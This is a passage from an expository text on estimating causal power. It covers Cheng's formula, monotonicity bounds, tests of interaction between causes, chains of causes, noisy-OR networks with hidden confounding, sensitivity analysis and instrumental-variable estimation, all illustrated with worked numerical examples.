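C may produce the effect in some cases and prevent it in others. A seat belt saves many people in crashes, but it may occasionally trap someone in a burning car. The noisy-OR model rules this out by assuming that adding C never prevents the effect. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone.

Tian and Pearl show how much follows from monotonicity and the absence of confounding alone. Each case belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it would show the effect only with C, only without C, both ways, or neither way. Let x be the share that would show it only with C, and y the share that would show it only without C. Without confounding, P1 is x plus the share that would show the effect both ways, and P0 is y plus the same share. Subtracting gives

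P1 − P0 = x − y

Monotonicity means that y is 0, so x equals the contrast, P1 − P0. A proportion 1 − P0 of all cases would not show the effect without C, and a proportion x would show it only with C. The probability of sufficiency is therefore x/(1 − P0), or (P1 − P0)/(1 − P0), which is Cheng's formula. The theorem also identifies the but-for probability, which matters in deciding whether C caused the effect in a particular case.

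This argument doesn't assume that C works independently of the background or that there are no unobserved preventers, so 0.5 remained the correct probability of sufficiency when either assumption failed. The assumptions are needed only to get from the probability of sufficiency to causal power, which also covers cases where C's success can't be observed.

Without monotonicity, y is unknown, and x is the contrast plus y. In the main example, C can prevent the effect in at most 20 cases of 100, because only 20 would show it without C. If it prevents none, x is 0.4. If it prevents all 20, then x is 0.6, and the 60 cases that had the effect with C are all cases that C produced. The probability of sufficiency lies between 0.4/0.8 and 0.6/0.8, or from 0.5 to 0.75. Tian and Pearl's general bounds are

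max(0, P1 − P0) / (1 − P0) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(P1, 1 − P0) / (1 − P0)

They prove that these bounds are sharp, so no one can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

The bounds are least informative when the contrast is zero. Suppose the effect occurs in half of people both with C and without it. In the noisy-OR model, C does nothing. Without monotonicity, C may do nothing to anyone, or it may produce the effect in half of people and prevent it in the other half, so the probability of sufficiency could be anything from 0 to 1.

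The theorem needs slightly less than the absence of confounding as defined so far. The effect only has to be as frequent among cases observed with C as it would be if every case had C, and as frequent among cases observed without C as it would be if none had it. Researchers can check this condition by comparing a survey with an experiment, but they cannot check the stronger condition that C occurs independently of how each case would respond both with and without it. Tian and Pearl prove, however, that the weaker condition and monotonicity together imply the stronger one.

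#### Testing and relaxing the assumption

Tian and Pearl also derive a test of monotonicity that requires both an experiment and a survey of the same population. Suppose the survey finds the effect in 50% of people, some with C and some without. In the experiment, the effect occurs in 45% of people assigned to C and 30% of people assigned to go without it. From the experiment alone, C looks like an ordinary producing cause. But giving C to everyone in the survey would change nothing for people who already had it, and the overall rate would fall from 50% to 45%. So C must prevent the effect in at least 5% of people.

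This test can count against the assumption that C never prevents the effect, but it can't confirm it. Data that pass are consistent with some model in which C never prevents the effect, but they may also be consistent with models in which it does. The survey helps only if it is confounded, because otherwise the test reduces to checking that P1 is at least P0. If prevention is clearly impossible on other grounds, a failed test suggests that the experiment and the survey sampled different populations.

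Researchers can also assume that prevention is rare rather than impossible. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian, 2026) traces this idea to Mueller and Pearl in 2023, who capped the share of prevented cases at a small number, ε. If C prevents the effect in at most 5% of cases in the main example, x lies between 0.4 and 0.45 and the probability of sufficiency lies between 0.5 and about 0.56, so a small violation of monotonicity changes the result only slightly.

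Hashimoto and his colleagues extend the approach to causes and effects with more than two levels. They use records of 649 students at two Portuguese schools, with four levels of weekly study time and three levels of exam score. One might assume, for example, that 99.5% of students would score at least as well studying more than ten hours a week as they would studying five to ten. A computer then finds the lowest and highest possible values of the quantity of interest among all mixtures of hidden responses that agree with the records and the assumption. If no mixture agrees with both, the assumption conflicts with the data, and the researcher has to revise it.

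### Are the assumptions too strong?

In 2005 the psychologists Luhmann and Ahn criticized Cheng's theory for relying on unrealistic assumptions that no one had validated individually. They also thought the theory was of little use to anyone who believes that causes are deterministic, meaning that a cause fails only when some other condition is missing. If C acts independently of everything else, its success cannot depend on another condition, so it should work either always or never, and no one would need a formula to estimate a power that must be 0 or 1.

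Cheng and Novick replied with an example about fruit. Suppose that dried orange peel always repels beetles and that no other peel ever does. Someone who doesn't know this suspects that citrus peel in general repels them. They dry the peel of three oranges, three lemons and three apples, put each in its own bag, and test the bags on beetles. Three of the six citrus bags repel the beetles, and none of the apple bags do. The power of citrus peel is 0.5, even though orange peel is fully deterministic. A power between 0 and 1 can simply mean that the person has described the cause too broadly. (Cheng and Novick mention that one of them believes the world is inherently random and the other does not.)

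Luhmann and Ahn objected that citrus peel is confounded with orange peel, so the person should withhold judgment. Cheng and Novick answered that orange peel is a rival description of the same cause, not a separate cause. If it were separate, citrus peel would have a power of 0.5, and orange peel, with a power of 1, would be present in half of the citrus bags. The beetles should then avoid 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 75% of those bags, but they avoid 50%. The objection would also rule out almost all causal knowledge, since nearly every description of a cause includes narrower ones. If rats that inhale tobacco smoke develop more lung cancer, it is reasonable to conclude that tobacco smoke causes it, even if only smoke from plants with a particular gene causes the cancer.

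This convincingly answers the argument from determinism. It does less to support the independence of the link and the background, because the example has no background. None of the apple bags repelled beetles, so P0 is 0, and it makes no difference whether q and B are independent. With smoking and asbestos, the missing condition might be a weakness in the lungs, which could easily affect both q and B.

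Luhmann and Ahn also argued that people should withhold judgment about causal power if any one of the assumptions fails. Cheng and Novick regard the assumptions as working hypotheses. A person starts with the simplest set and adopts a more complicated one if there is reason to doubt that set. For example, a traveller in a new country sensibly assumes that soap kills germs there too, although something in the water might interfere. Cheng and Novick had considered 22 sets of assumptions by then, and more than one set leads to the same formula. For instance, C may interact with a background factor, provided that the factor is equally common wherever someone applies the estimate. On their view, people should withhold judgment only if none of the models they are willing to consider gives an answer.

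Cheng and Novick think it is impossible in general to validate each assumption separately, because theories are often about things that no one can observe. They test the assumptions jointly, through the theory's predictions. But the experiments they cite are about how people judge causes, so accurate predictions there support the claim that people reason as though the assumptions were true, not that smoking and asbestos work independently. Cheng and Novick seem to accept this, since they claim only that the inference is valid, not that its conclusions are true. In practice, their defence is strongest when someone uses the estimate to predict what C would do in conditions like those in which it was measured. Tian and Pearl's theorem supports this use with fewer assumptions. Anyone who treats the same number as the strength of C in all conditions still needs a specific reason to believe that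 C works independently of the other causes and that nothing unobserved blocks it.

### What randomization secures

Cheng thinks the best way to make the other causes occur independently of C is to manipulate C. When people can't do this, they can look for observed cases in which the other causes seem equally common with and without C, but they should be less confident in the result.

Assigning C by coin toss gives both groups about the same mixture of q, B and F, so there is no confounding apart from chance differences. But the toss does not change how q, B and F go together within a person, remove a preventer from the population, or ensure that C never protects anyone. Without monotonicity, even a perfect randomized trial of the main example would therefore narrow the probability of sufficiency only to between 0.5 and 0.75, and would not establish that causal power is 0.5.

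If we test people in whom the effect never occurs without C, then B is always 0, and it no longer matters whether q and B are independent. Monotonicity no longer matters either, because there is no effect for C to prevent. This is another reason for Cheng's advice to test a producing cause where the other causes are absent, although people there may differ from people elsewhere.

Unobserved preventers remain a problem even then. If the effect occurs in half of the cases with C and never without it, the power of C could be 0.5, or it could be 1 if a preventer blocks the effect half the time. Only a high frequency of the effect with C limits this possibility. If the effect occurs in 95% of cases with C and never without it, the power of C must be at least 0.95. In the asbestos population, the effect also occurs in 95% of cases with C, but it occurs in 90% of cases without C, so the power could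 be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

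## Estimating with several observed causes and with chains of causes

Cheng's formula treats every cause other than C as background, but the data often include one of those other causes. Call it D, and suppose the rates in the main example, 0.2 and 0.6, come from cases without D. Among cases with D, the effect occurs at a rate of 0.6 without C and 0.8 with C.

| | D absent | D present |
|---|---|---|
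| Rate of the effect without C | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rate of the effect with C | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Estimated power of C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each column gives a separate estimate of C's power. Without D it is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5, and with D it is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. C raises the rate by only half as much in the second column because only 40 cases in 100 there would lack the effect without C, compared with 80 in the first.

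Ignoring D does not distort the estimate if D occurs independently of C, because D is then one more background cause. If half of the cases with C and half of the cases without it have D, the overall rates are 0.7 with C and 0.4 without it, and the formula gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 again. But if 80% of cases with C have D and only 20% of cases without C do, the overall rates become 0.76 and 0.28, and the formula gives 0.67, because some of D's effect is now attributed to C. When two causes are correlated like this, Cheng's method, as Glymour summarizes it, is to apply the formula only to cases without D.

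### Testing whether two causes work independently

If C, D and the background all work independently, the rate with both causes present can be calculated from the other three rates. D's power is 0.5, calculated in the same way as C's. A case with both causes does not show the effect only if the background, C and D all fail to produce it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The effect should occur in the other 80% of these cases, as it does in the table.

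The two estimates of C's power agree if and only if the observed joint rate matches this prediction, so comparing them tests whether C and D influence the effect independently. The test requires data on both causes.

Now suppose the effect occurs in 95% of cases with both causes. The estimate without D is still 0.5, but the estimate with D becomes (0.95 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.875. In *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence*, Novick and Cheng explain such a difference by treating the combination of C and D as a third cause. In one of their examples, a virus or low resistance alone typically doesn't cause flu, but the two together often do. Among cases with D, the combination is present exactly when C is, so the estimate mixes its influence with C's. The combination is absent from cases without D, so Novick and Cheng use those to estimate the power of C alone.

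The conjunctive power of C and D is the probability that their combination, when both are present, produces the effect, whether or not another cause also does. Novick and Cheng calculate it with Cheng's formula, using as the base rate the rate that the separate causes would produce by themselves:

conjunctive power = (observed joint rate − expected joint rate) / (1 − expected joint rate)

This gives (0.95 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.75. Of 100 cases with both causes, C, D and the background working separately would leave 20 without the effect, and the combination produces it in 15 of those. The earlier figure of 0.875 is the probability that C alone or the combination (or both) succeeds, which is 1 − (0.5 × 0.25).

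A joint rate below 0.8 would suggest that the combination prevents the effect. If the joint rate were 0.7, its preventive power would be (0.8 − 0.7)/0.8 = 0.125. Novick and Cheng derive similar formulas for pairs in which one or both causes prevent the effect. For example, snow-covered roads keep people away from a high school basketball game and a winning team draws them in, and the two together may have more or less effect than one would expect from each. As with a single cause, the power cannot be calculated for some frequencies. If C alone always produces the effect, the expected joint rate is 1, and the power of the combination to produce the effect is undefined.

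#### Why the contrast is a poor test of interaction

A more common test subtracts one contrast from another. In the table, C raises the rate by 0.2 where D is present and by 0.4 where D is absent. The difference is −0.2, which suggests that C and D together partly prevent the effect. Novick and Cheng used this measure in their earlier theory, and they note that it matches a standard measure in Rothman and Greenland's well-regarded epidemiology textbook.

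But C and D do not interfere with each other in the table. The contrast is smaller where D is present only because the base rate is higher there. Novick and Cheng give the example of two causes that each always produce an effect that never occurs otherwise. When both are present, the effect also always occurs. The difference between the contrasts is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1, which would mean that the two causes together prevent the effect, although nothing prevented it. Novick and Cheng's formulas give a preventive power of 0 and leave the power to produce the effect undefined.

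#### What the test can miss

A disagreement shows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one. In the example with a joint rate of 0.95, Novick and Cheng assume that the links of C and D are independent, so the extra cases must come from a combination. But C and D could instead work on mostly different people. If 6.25% of people responded to neither cause, instead of the 25% that independence implies, the joint rate would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.0625) = 0.95 without any third cause, and all four rates would be the same as under Novick and Cheng's explanation.

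An unobserved preventer also makes the two estimates disagree. In the main example, if a preventer blocks the effect in 20% of cases, C's power is 0.67, not 0.5. If D has the same power, the effect occurs in about 73% of cases where both causes are present. The estimate of C's power is then about 0.33 where D is present, compared with 0.5 where D is absent. C and D therefore seem to interfere with each other, although they work independently and the preventer blocks the effect regardless of which cause produced it.

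The test can also pass when C depends on the background. Suppose C works better in people who are vulnerable to the background causes. Both estimates then leave out the same vulnerable people and describe how often C works in those whom the background has not affected. The estimates therefore agree, as long as D's success gives no further information about C's. Agreement is evidence that C works independently of D, but little evidence that C works independently of unrecorded causes.

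### When holding D fixed creates a dependence

Comparing cases with the same value of D is safe when D is a separate cause, but it can produce an error if D is partly an effect of C. Suppose half of smokers and half of nonsmokers breathe asbestos, and nobody records it. Asbestos always causes a cough, and it gives lung cancer to 40% of the people who breathe it. Smoking causes a cough in half of smokers, and its power to produce lung cancer is 0.5. The cough does not cause cancer.

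Lung cancer then occurs in 20% of nonsmokers and 60% of smokers, as in the main example, and the formula correctly gives 0.5. If a researcher compares only people who cough, all the nonsmokers in the comparison have breathed asbestos, since nothing else gave them a cough, and 40% of them have cancer. Out of 100 smokers, 75 cough, and only 50 of those 75 have breathed asbestos. About 63% of the smokers who cough have cancer, so the formula gives (0.63 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.39. This estimate is too low because smoking and asbestos, which are independent in the whole population, are not independent among people who cough.

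In *Learning Causes*, Glymour describes how two variables that both influence a third generally become associated among cases selected by the third. In the noisy-OR model, however, two independent causes remain independent among cases in which their common effect is absent. *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) uses this exception throughout its method. For example, among people who don't cough, nobody has breathed asbestos, lung cancer occurs in none of the nonsmokers and half of the smokers, and the formula gives 0.5 again.

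This holds even if asbestos does not always cause a cough. If someone has no cough, smoking was either absent or failed to cause one, and the same goes for asbestos. Both must hold, so learning that the person smokes does not change the probability that they breathed asbestos. If someone has a cough, only one of the two causes is needed to explain it, so ruling out one makes the other more likely.

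The exception depends on how the causes combine. If a cough required both smoke and asbestos, a smoker without a cough would be less likely to have breathed asbestos, so selecting people without a cough would create the dependence. If smoking prevented a cough that asbestos would otherwise cause, the safe comparison would be among people who cough, because a cough would then mean that asbestos had caused it and smoking had not prevented it.

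Cases without D are therefore preferable both because C and D cannot act in combination there and because, in a noisy-OR model, selecting these cases does not link C to the background. The cough example would also fail the agreement test, with estimates of 0.5 and 0.39, even though smoking and coughing do not interact to produce cancer. An influence of C on D therefore needs to be ruled out before a disagreement is attributed to interaction.

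### A cause that never occurs alone

Sometimes the cases needed for the comparison don't exist. Glymour considers a cause D that occurs only when C produces it, where C and D can each produce E. Suppose a sprinkler goes off only in a fire, and fire and water can each ruin a painting. Estimating the power of the water by the usual rule requires rooms with water and no fire, but there aren't any.

Glymour solves this by intervening on D. If someone turns on the sprinkler in rooms without a fire, the share of paintings ruined there gives the power of the water, provided nothing else ruins them. If something else does, one can compare these rooms with similar dry rooms and apply Cheng's formula. The method also assumes that the water does as much damage when a person turns it on as when a fire does.

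D's power can sometimes be computed without such an intervention. If the sprinkler sometimes fails, there are fires with water and fires without it, and under the noisy-OR assumptions, applying the formula to fires alone gives the power of the water. For example, if the effect's rate is 0.8 when C and D are both present and 0.6 when only C is, D's power is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Glymour's conclusion that D's power cannot be computed without the intervention is true only of the method that looks at cases without C.

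This second method is risky because it depends entirely on D working independently of C. A sprinkler puts out fires, so fewer paintings might be ruined in fires with water than in fires without it, and the water would seem to protect paintings. The agreement test could reveal the problem, but only if there are cases with D alone. If D occurs whenever C does, even the comparison within fires is impossible, and only an intervention can separate the two causes.

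### Chains of causes

The fire can also ruin a painting by setting off the sprinkler, so its strength as a cause can mean two things. Glymour calls the power of C along its direct link to E its *direct power*, and its power along all paths to E its *total power*. The fire's direct power covers only burning, while its total power also includes water damage. Someone deciding whether to replace the sprinkler needs to know the direct power, while someone insuring the paintings with the current sprinkler in place needs the total power.

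Suppose C produces an intermediate cause M, and M produces E. C produces E through this chain only when both links work. If each link has a power of 0.5 and C has no direct power, the total power of C is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If C also has a direct power of 0.2, its total power is the probability that at least one of the two paths works, which is 1 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0.4.

When paths overlap, the part they share counts only once. Suppose that C produces M with a power of 0.5, and that M produces E by two separate routes, each with a power of 0.5. The power of M to produce E is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, so the total power of C to produce E is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Treating the two complete paths as independent would give 1 − (0.75 × 0.75), or about 0.44, which is too high because both paths fail whenever C fails to produce M.

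#### Why the formula fails from end to end

Applying Cheng's formula to C and E while ignoring M works if nothing except C produces M, but not if M has unobserved causes of its own. In the simple chain, with both links at 0.5, suppose that background causes produce M in 20% of cases and that nothing except M produces E.

Without C, M occurs in 20% of cases, and E in half of those, so P0 is 0.1. With C, M occurs in 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60% of cases, and E in half of those, so P1 is 0.3. The formula gives

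(0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.222

The total power of C is 0.25. Random assignment of C would not remove the error, and neither would a larger sample.

The formula is wrong here because it requires the link from C to E to be independent of the background that produces E. In a chain, C and M's other causes both influence E through the link from M to E, so neither can produce E in a case where that link fails.

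Counting cases shows why the formula underestimates the power of C. In 100 cases, the link from M to E would work in 50. In 10 of those 50, the background causes produce M, so E occurs without C. The formula removes these 10 cases and calculates how often C would succeed in the other 90. The link would work in only 40 of the 90, and C would produce M in half of those 40, so C would succeed in 20 of the 90 cases, or 0.222. In the 10 removed cases, the link always works, so C would succeed in 5 of them. Including them gives 25 successes in 100 cases, or 0.25.

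If a is the power of C to produce M, b is the power of M to produce E, and u is the probability that the background produces M, the formula gives

ab(1 − u) / (1 − ub)

This equals ab only if nothing else produces M or if M always produces E. The table shows how the estimate falls when both links have a power of 0.5.

| How often background causes produce M | End-to-end estimate | Product of the two powers |
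|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.25 |

Causal power was supposed not to depend on the frequency of other causes, but the end-to-end estimate changes with the frequency of M's other causes. Independent background causes that produce E without going through M cancel out of the formula, as they do for a single link. The same error arises if M prevents E, because the formula for preventive power then gives the same expression.

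The figure of 0.222 still correctly predicts how often C would produce E in cases that lack E, as long as the other causes of M stay equally common. To get the total power of C, one has to estimate the strength of each link separately and multiply the results. M occurs in 60% of cases with C and 20% of cases without it, so the strength of the first link is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. E occurs in half of the cases with M and in none of the others, so the strength of the second link is also 0.5. The product is 0.25. This method requires data on M, and it requires that M and E have no unobserved cause in common.

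#### Glymour's rule for paths

Glymour had proposed the shortcut for networks of any size. In *Learning Causes*, he states that one can find the total power of C in two ways. One is to multiply the powers of the links along each path from C to E, and then find the probability that at least one path succeeds. The other is to apply Cheng's formula to C and E, using only cases where every other observed cause of E, apart from C's effects, is absent. In his worked example, one of the intermediate causes also has an unobserved cause. He multiplies the probabilities for C's influence and the unobserved cause's influence as if they were independent, although both must pass along the same link.

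Hyttinen and colleagues point out that the rule is false, because Cheng's formula, applied to a cause and a distant effect, does not always give the same figure as combining the links along the paths between them. The simple chain above, with 0.222 and 0.25, is a counterexample. Glymour's first method is still correct if one estimates each link separately. Danks and Glymour (2013), in *Linearity Properties of Bayes Nets with Binary Variables*, make the same mistake when they treat C as an instrument, a variable that researchers use to estimate the power of M on E when the two share an unobserved cause.

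In the same work, Danks and Glymour do prove that if a single chain connects two variables, the correlation between its ends is the product of the correlations along its links. The contrast also multiplies along such a chain. In the example, C raises the frequency of M by 0.4 and M raises the frequency of E by 0.5, so C raises the frequency of E by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The contrast is a worse measure of strength than causal power for a single link, but it is easier to calculate along a chain. Danks and Glymour also show that when several paths connect two variables, the correlations along them do not simply add up as they would in a linear model, where each cause adds a fixed amount to its effect.

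### Which experiments reveal every link

Observation alone is enough to estimate each link separately if each variable has its own unobserved causes, independent of all the others. Feng and Chen (2021), in *Causal Inference for Influence Propagation*, prove this for noisy-OR networks of any size, which they use to model how a product or an idea spreads between people. They estimate the power of one cause by comparing cases where none of the effect's observed causes are present with cases where only that one is. The method fails only when unobserved causes always produce the effect.

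If two observed variables share an unobserved cause, these comparisons can give wrong estimates. Hyttinen and colleagues allow the unobserved causes to be correlated in any way, as long as the links between observed variables are independent of those causes and of each other. They prove that researchers can then recover every link from observational data and a set of experiments that, for every ordered pair of variables, includes at least one that randomizes the first and lets the second vary naturally.

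For C, M and E, randomizing each variable in its own experiment is enough. If researchers already know that E cannot influence C or M and that M cannot influence C, the experiments on C and M are enough.

The proof also gives a procedure for estimation. First, the researchers put the variables in causal order by randomizing each one and checking which others change. Next, they apply Cheng's formula to variables that are adjacent in that order. For variables that are further apart, they apply the formula only to cases in which every variable between the two is absent, which blocks the indirect paths and leaves the direct power. This selection is safe because choosing cases where a common effect is absent does not create a dependence between its causes. Finally, they use the link strengths and the data collected without intervention to calculate how often each combination of background influences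 occurs. For three variables, this means solving eight equations with eight unknowns.

An example shows why the variables in between must be absent. Suppose C has a direct power of 0.2 to produce E, and the links from C to M and from M to E each have a power of 0.5. An unobserved cause, present in 20% of cases, always produces M and produces E half the time. Researchers randomize C. Among cases with M, E occurs in 75% of those without C and 67% of those with C, so C appears to prevent E. This is because every case that has M without C also has the unobserved cause. Among cases without M, E never occurs without C and occurs in 20% of cases with C, which is the correct direct power.

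Hyttinen and colleagues also show that, without the noisy-OR assumption, experiments that randomize one variable at a time may not reveal what two causes do together. They construct two models of three variables that give identical results in observational data and in every experiment that randomizes a single variable. In both models, switching off the first two variables together makes the third occur half the time. Switching them both on makes it occur 60% of the time in one model and about 47% of the time in the other. Someone who wanted the third variable to occur could not tell from these data whether to switch the first two on or off, and would have to randomize both in the same experiment to find out. The noisy-OR assumption removes this ambiguity because, under it, the powers of two causes determine their combined effect.

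Randomizing one variable at a time takes as many experiments as there are variables, but randomizing several at once can take fewer. With eight variables, researchers can give each a different three-digit binary number. For each digit, one experiment randomizes the four variables that have a 1 there, and another randomizes the other four. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so for every ordered pair, at least one of these six experiments randomizes the first variable but not the second. The saving grows with the number of variables. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) gives a bound under which 14 experiments are enough for 100 variables if each experiment can randomize up to 50 of them. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) adapted constructions of this kind from combinatorics to choose experiments.

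The data described in the theorem would be sufficient if the frequencies were exact. With real data, requiring all the variables in between to be absent may leave very few cases to compare. Hyttinen and colleagues therefore propose holding only as many variables absent as needed to block the known paths, and, for small networks, a method that fits all the data at once. In simulations with eight variables and a total of 1,000 cases, estimates from the second method correlated at about 0.9 with the true powers. They also simulated networks in which causes interacted, which violates the noisy-OR assumption. Their method then predicted new experiments better than an ordinary network without hidden causes when there was confounding but no interaction, and worse when there was interaction but no confounding. When both were present, there was little difference.

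## Estimating when the unobserved cause is correlated with the observed one

The formula for causal power treats P0, the rate of the effect without C, as the rate at which the background produces the effect in cases with C. This is wrong if the background produces the effect more or less often where C is present. Cheng gives the example of someone who notices that breast-feeding mothers are more absent-minded than other mothers of infants. Breast-feeding mothers may also sleep less, because they are usually the ones who get up at night, and lack of sleep makes people absent-minded. The rates of absent-mindedness could then differ even if breast-feeding had no effect on attention.

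### How far the estimate can move

Let w1 be the probability that the background produces the effect in a case with C. In a case without C, this probability is still P0. Suppose also that the link variable q is independent of both C and the background. A case with C escapes the effect only if the background and C both fail, so

1 − P1 = (1 − w1)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (P1 − w1) / (1 − w1)

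P0 does not appear in this formula. It appeared in the earlier one only because w1 equals P0 when there is no confounding. The table shows the main example, where P1 is 0.6 and P0 is 0.2.

| How often the background works in cases with C, w1 | Causal power of C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 (no confounding) | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose E occurs in 60 of 100 cases with C. If the background produces E in all 60, C may do nothing. If the background never produces E in those 100 cases, C must have produced all 60 effects. Frequencies alone therefore show only that p is between 0 and P1, however many cases there are. Hyttinen and colleagues make a similar point about noisy-OR networks, showing that if no experiment sets C while leaving E free, nobody can distinguish an influence of C on E from a hidden cause of both.

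Cheng's equation for the contrast separates the two sources of the difference:

P1 − P0 = p(1 − w1) + (w1 − P0)

The first term is what C adds to the rate, and the second is the difference in the background. If w1 is 0.3, C contributes 30 of the 40 percentage points and the background contributes 10. If w1 is 0.1, C contributes 50 points and the background offsets 10 of them.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis. It turns a general concern about hidden causes into a question about how large w1 could be. To explain the whole contrast in the main example, background causes would have to produce the effect three times as often with C as without it. If w1 is at most 0.3, C's power is at least 0.43. Knowledge of the hidden cause can also limit w1, which is the probability that the hidden cause is present when C is present, multiplied by the hidden cause's power.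 If the only plausible hidden cause has a power of 0.5 or less, w1 cannot exceed 0.5 even if that cause always accompanies C, so C's power is at least 0.2.

The assumption about q can also fail, because people often keep using a remedy that works for them, which makes q more common among cases with C. The formula then gives the power of C among the people who use it, which may be higher than its power in everyone else.

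### Randomizing C or recording the common cause

Suppose a town offers a training course, and researchers want to know its power to get people jobs. Half of the people in the town have a relative in the trade. The relatives persuade half of these people to enrol and find jobs for half of them, independently of whether they enrol. Nobody else enrols, and nobody finds a job without help from the course or a relative. The course gets jobs for half of the people who take it, whether or not a relative also finds them one. The researchers record who enrolled and who found a job, but they know nothing about the relatives.

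Out of 320 people, 80 enrol and 60 of those find a job, a rate of 0.75. Of the other 240, 40 find a job, a rate of about 0.167. Cheng's formula gives (0.75 − 0.167)/(1 − 0.167) = 0.70, but the true power is 0.5. Everyone who enrolled has a relative in the trade, so w1 is 0.5, and the sensitivity formula gives (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The researchers cannot do this second calculation because they don't know w1.

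The best remedy is to assign places on the course by coin toss. Relatives would then find jobs for a quarter of the people in each group. The job rate would be 0.625 with the course and 0.25 without it, and Cheng's formula would give 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. The researchers could then return to their survey and work out that w1 had been 0.5. Combining experimental and survey data in this way also helps in deciding whether a cause produced the effect in a single case.

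If nobody can assign C, the next remedy is to record the common cause and compare cases that are alike in it. Among the 160 people with a relative in the trade, the 80 who took the course had a job rate of 0.75 and the 80 who did not had a rate of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Cheng's usual comparison, among cases without the other cause, is impossible here because nobody without a relative in the trade took the course.

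Adjustment corrects only for recorded causes. Hernán and Robins (2006), in *Instruments for Causal Inference*, discuss an observational study that compared selective anti-inflammatory drugs with older, nonselective ones. A randomized trial had estimated the difference in risk at −0.47, where a negative number means that the selective drugs lower the risk. Adjusting for most of the known risk factors moved the observational estimate only from 0.10 to 0.07.

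### Using an instrument

When nobody can randomize C or record the common causes, an instrument can help. An instrument, Z, is an observed variable that changes how often C occurs, affects E only through C, and is independent of the background. In a trial where some patients do not take their assigned treatment, the assignment can be an instrument. Van der Laan, Hubbard and Jewell (2004), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials with Noncompliance*, mention several others. For example, hospitals differ in whether they usually treat a ruptured brain aneurysm by clipping it or by working from inside the blood vessel, so the hospital can be an instrument for the treatment. In the anti-inflammatory study, the instrument was the kind of drug the doctor had prescribed to the previous patient.

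Suppose the researchers in the town toss a coin to decide whom to invite to the course. The invitation persuades half of those who receive it to enrol, independently of what their relatives do. The table shows 320 people who were not invited, as before, and 320 who were. The numbers in brackets are shares of each group.

| | Not invited, Z = 0 | Invited, Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No course, no job | 200 (0.625) | 100 (0.3125) |
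| No course, job | 40 (0.125) | 20 (0.0625) |
| Course, no job | 20 (0.0625) | 70 (0.21875) |
| Course, job | 60 (0.1875) | 130 (0.40625) |

Inviting people raises enrolment from 80 to 200 and the number with jobs from 100 to 150. The coin toss makes relatives equally common in both groups, and the invitation itself gets no one a job, so the 50 extra jobs must come from the course.

#### The ratio formula and its error

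Danks and Glymour proposed estimating the power of C from these numbers. They use Cheng's formula to calculate Z's power to produce E and its power to produce C, then divide the first by the second. They reason that Z produces E only through C, so its power to produce E should be the product of the powers of the links from Z to C and from C to E.

The power of the invitation to produce enrolment is (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.5, which is correct. Its power to produce a job is estimated as (0.46875 − 0.3125)/(1 − 0.3125), or about 0.227. Dividing the second power by the first gives an estimate of about 0.45 for the power of the course, but the true value is 0.5.

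The error is the one that arises in chains, where two influences share a link. Written out in full, Danks and Glymour's own model is

E = (q and r and Z) or [((q and s) or t) and U]

Here U is the hidden common cause, r is the link variable from Z to C, and s and t are the link variables from U to C and from U to E. The link variable q, from C to E, appears on both sides of the central "or". Cheng's formula requires the two sides to be independent, but sharing q makes them dependent. As in a chain, the estimate is too low unless C never occurs without Z or C always produces E.

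#### A corrected formula

The correct formula follows from counting the cases in which the background does not work. A case with neither C nor E must have B = 0. A case with C but without E must have B = 0 and q = 0. Since q is 0 in a proportion 1 − p of all cases, regardless of C, Z and the background, each case with C but without E represents 1/(1 − p) cases that have C and B = 0. For either value of Z, therefore,

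P(B = 0) = P(C = 0, E = 0 | Z) + P(C = 1, E = 0 | Z) / (1 − p)

The vertical bar means "given". Because Z is independent of the background, the left side must be the same in both groups, so we can check any proposed value of p against the table. For p = 0.5, the uninvited group has 200 + 20/0.5 = 240 people with B = 0, and the invited group has 100 + 70/0.5 = 240.

| Proposed power of the course | Uninvited people with B = 0 | Invited people with B = 0 |
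|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (ratio formula) | 236 | 227 |
| 0.50 | 240 | 240 |
| 0.70 (ignoring the relatives) | 267 | 333 |

Only 0.5 gives equal numbers. The estimate of 0.70 even requires 333 people in a group of 320.

To solve for p directly, set the two expressions for P(B = 0) equal and rearrange:

1 − p = [P(C = 1, E = 0 | Z = 1) − P(C = 1, E = 0 | Z = 0)] / [P(C = 0, E = 0 | Z = 0) − P(C = 0, E = 0 | Z = 1)]

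Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

p = [P(E = 1 | Z = 1) − P(E = 1 | Z = 0)] / [P(C = 0, E = 0 | Z = 0) − P(C = 0, E = 0 | Z = 1)]

For the course, this is (0.46875 − 0.3125)/(0.625 − 0.3125) = 0.15625/0.3125 = 0.5.

The invitation reduced the number of people with neither the course nor a job from 200 to 100. The 100 people who account for this drop enrolled because of the invitation, and no relative would have found them a job. Fifty of them got a job.

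The corrected formula makes no assumption about how Z and the hidden cause combine to produce C, whereas the ratio formula does because it uses Cheng's formula for the link from Z to C. For a cause that prevents the effect, the same argument applies with E = 0 and E = 1 exchanged throughout.

### Multiplicative structural mean models

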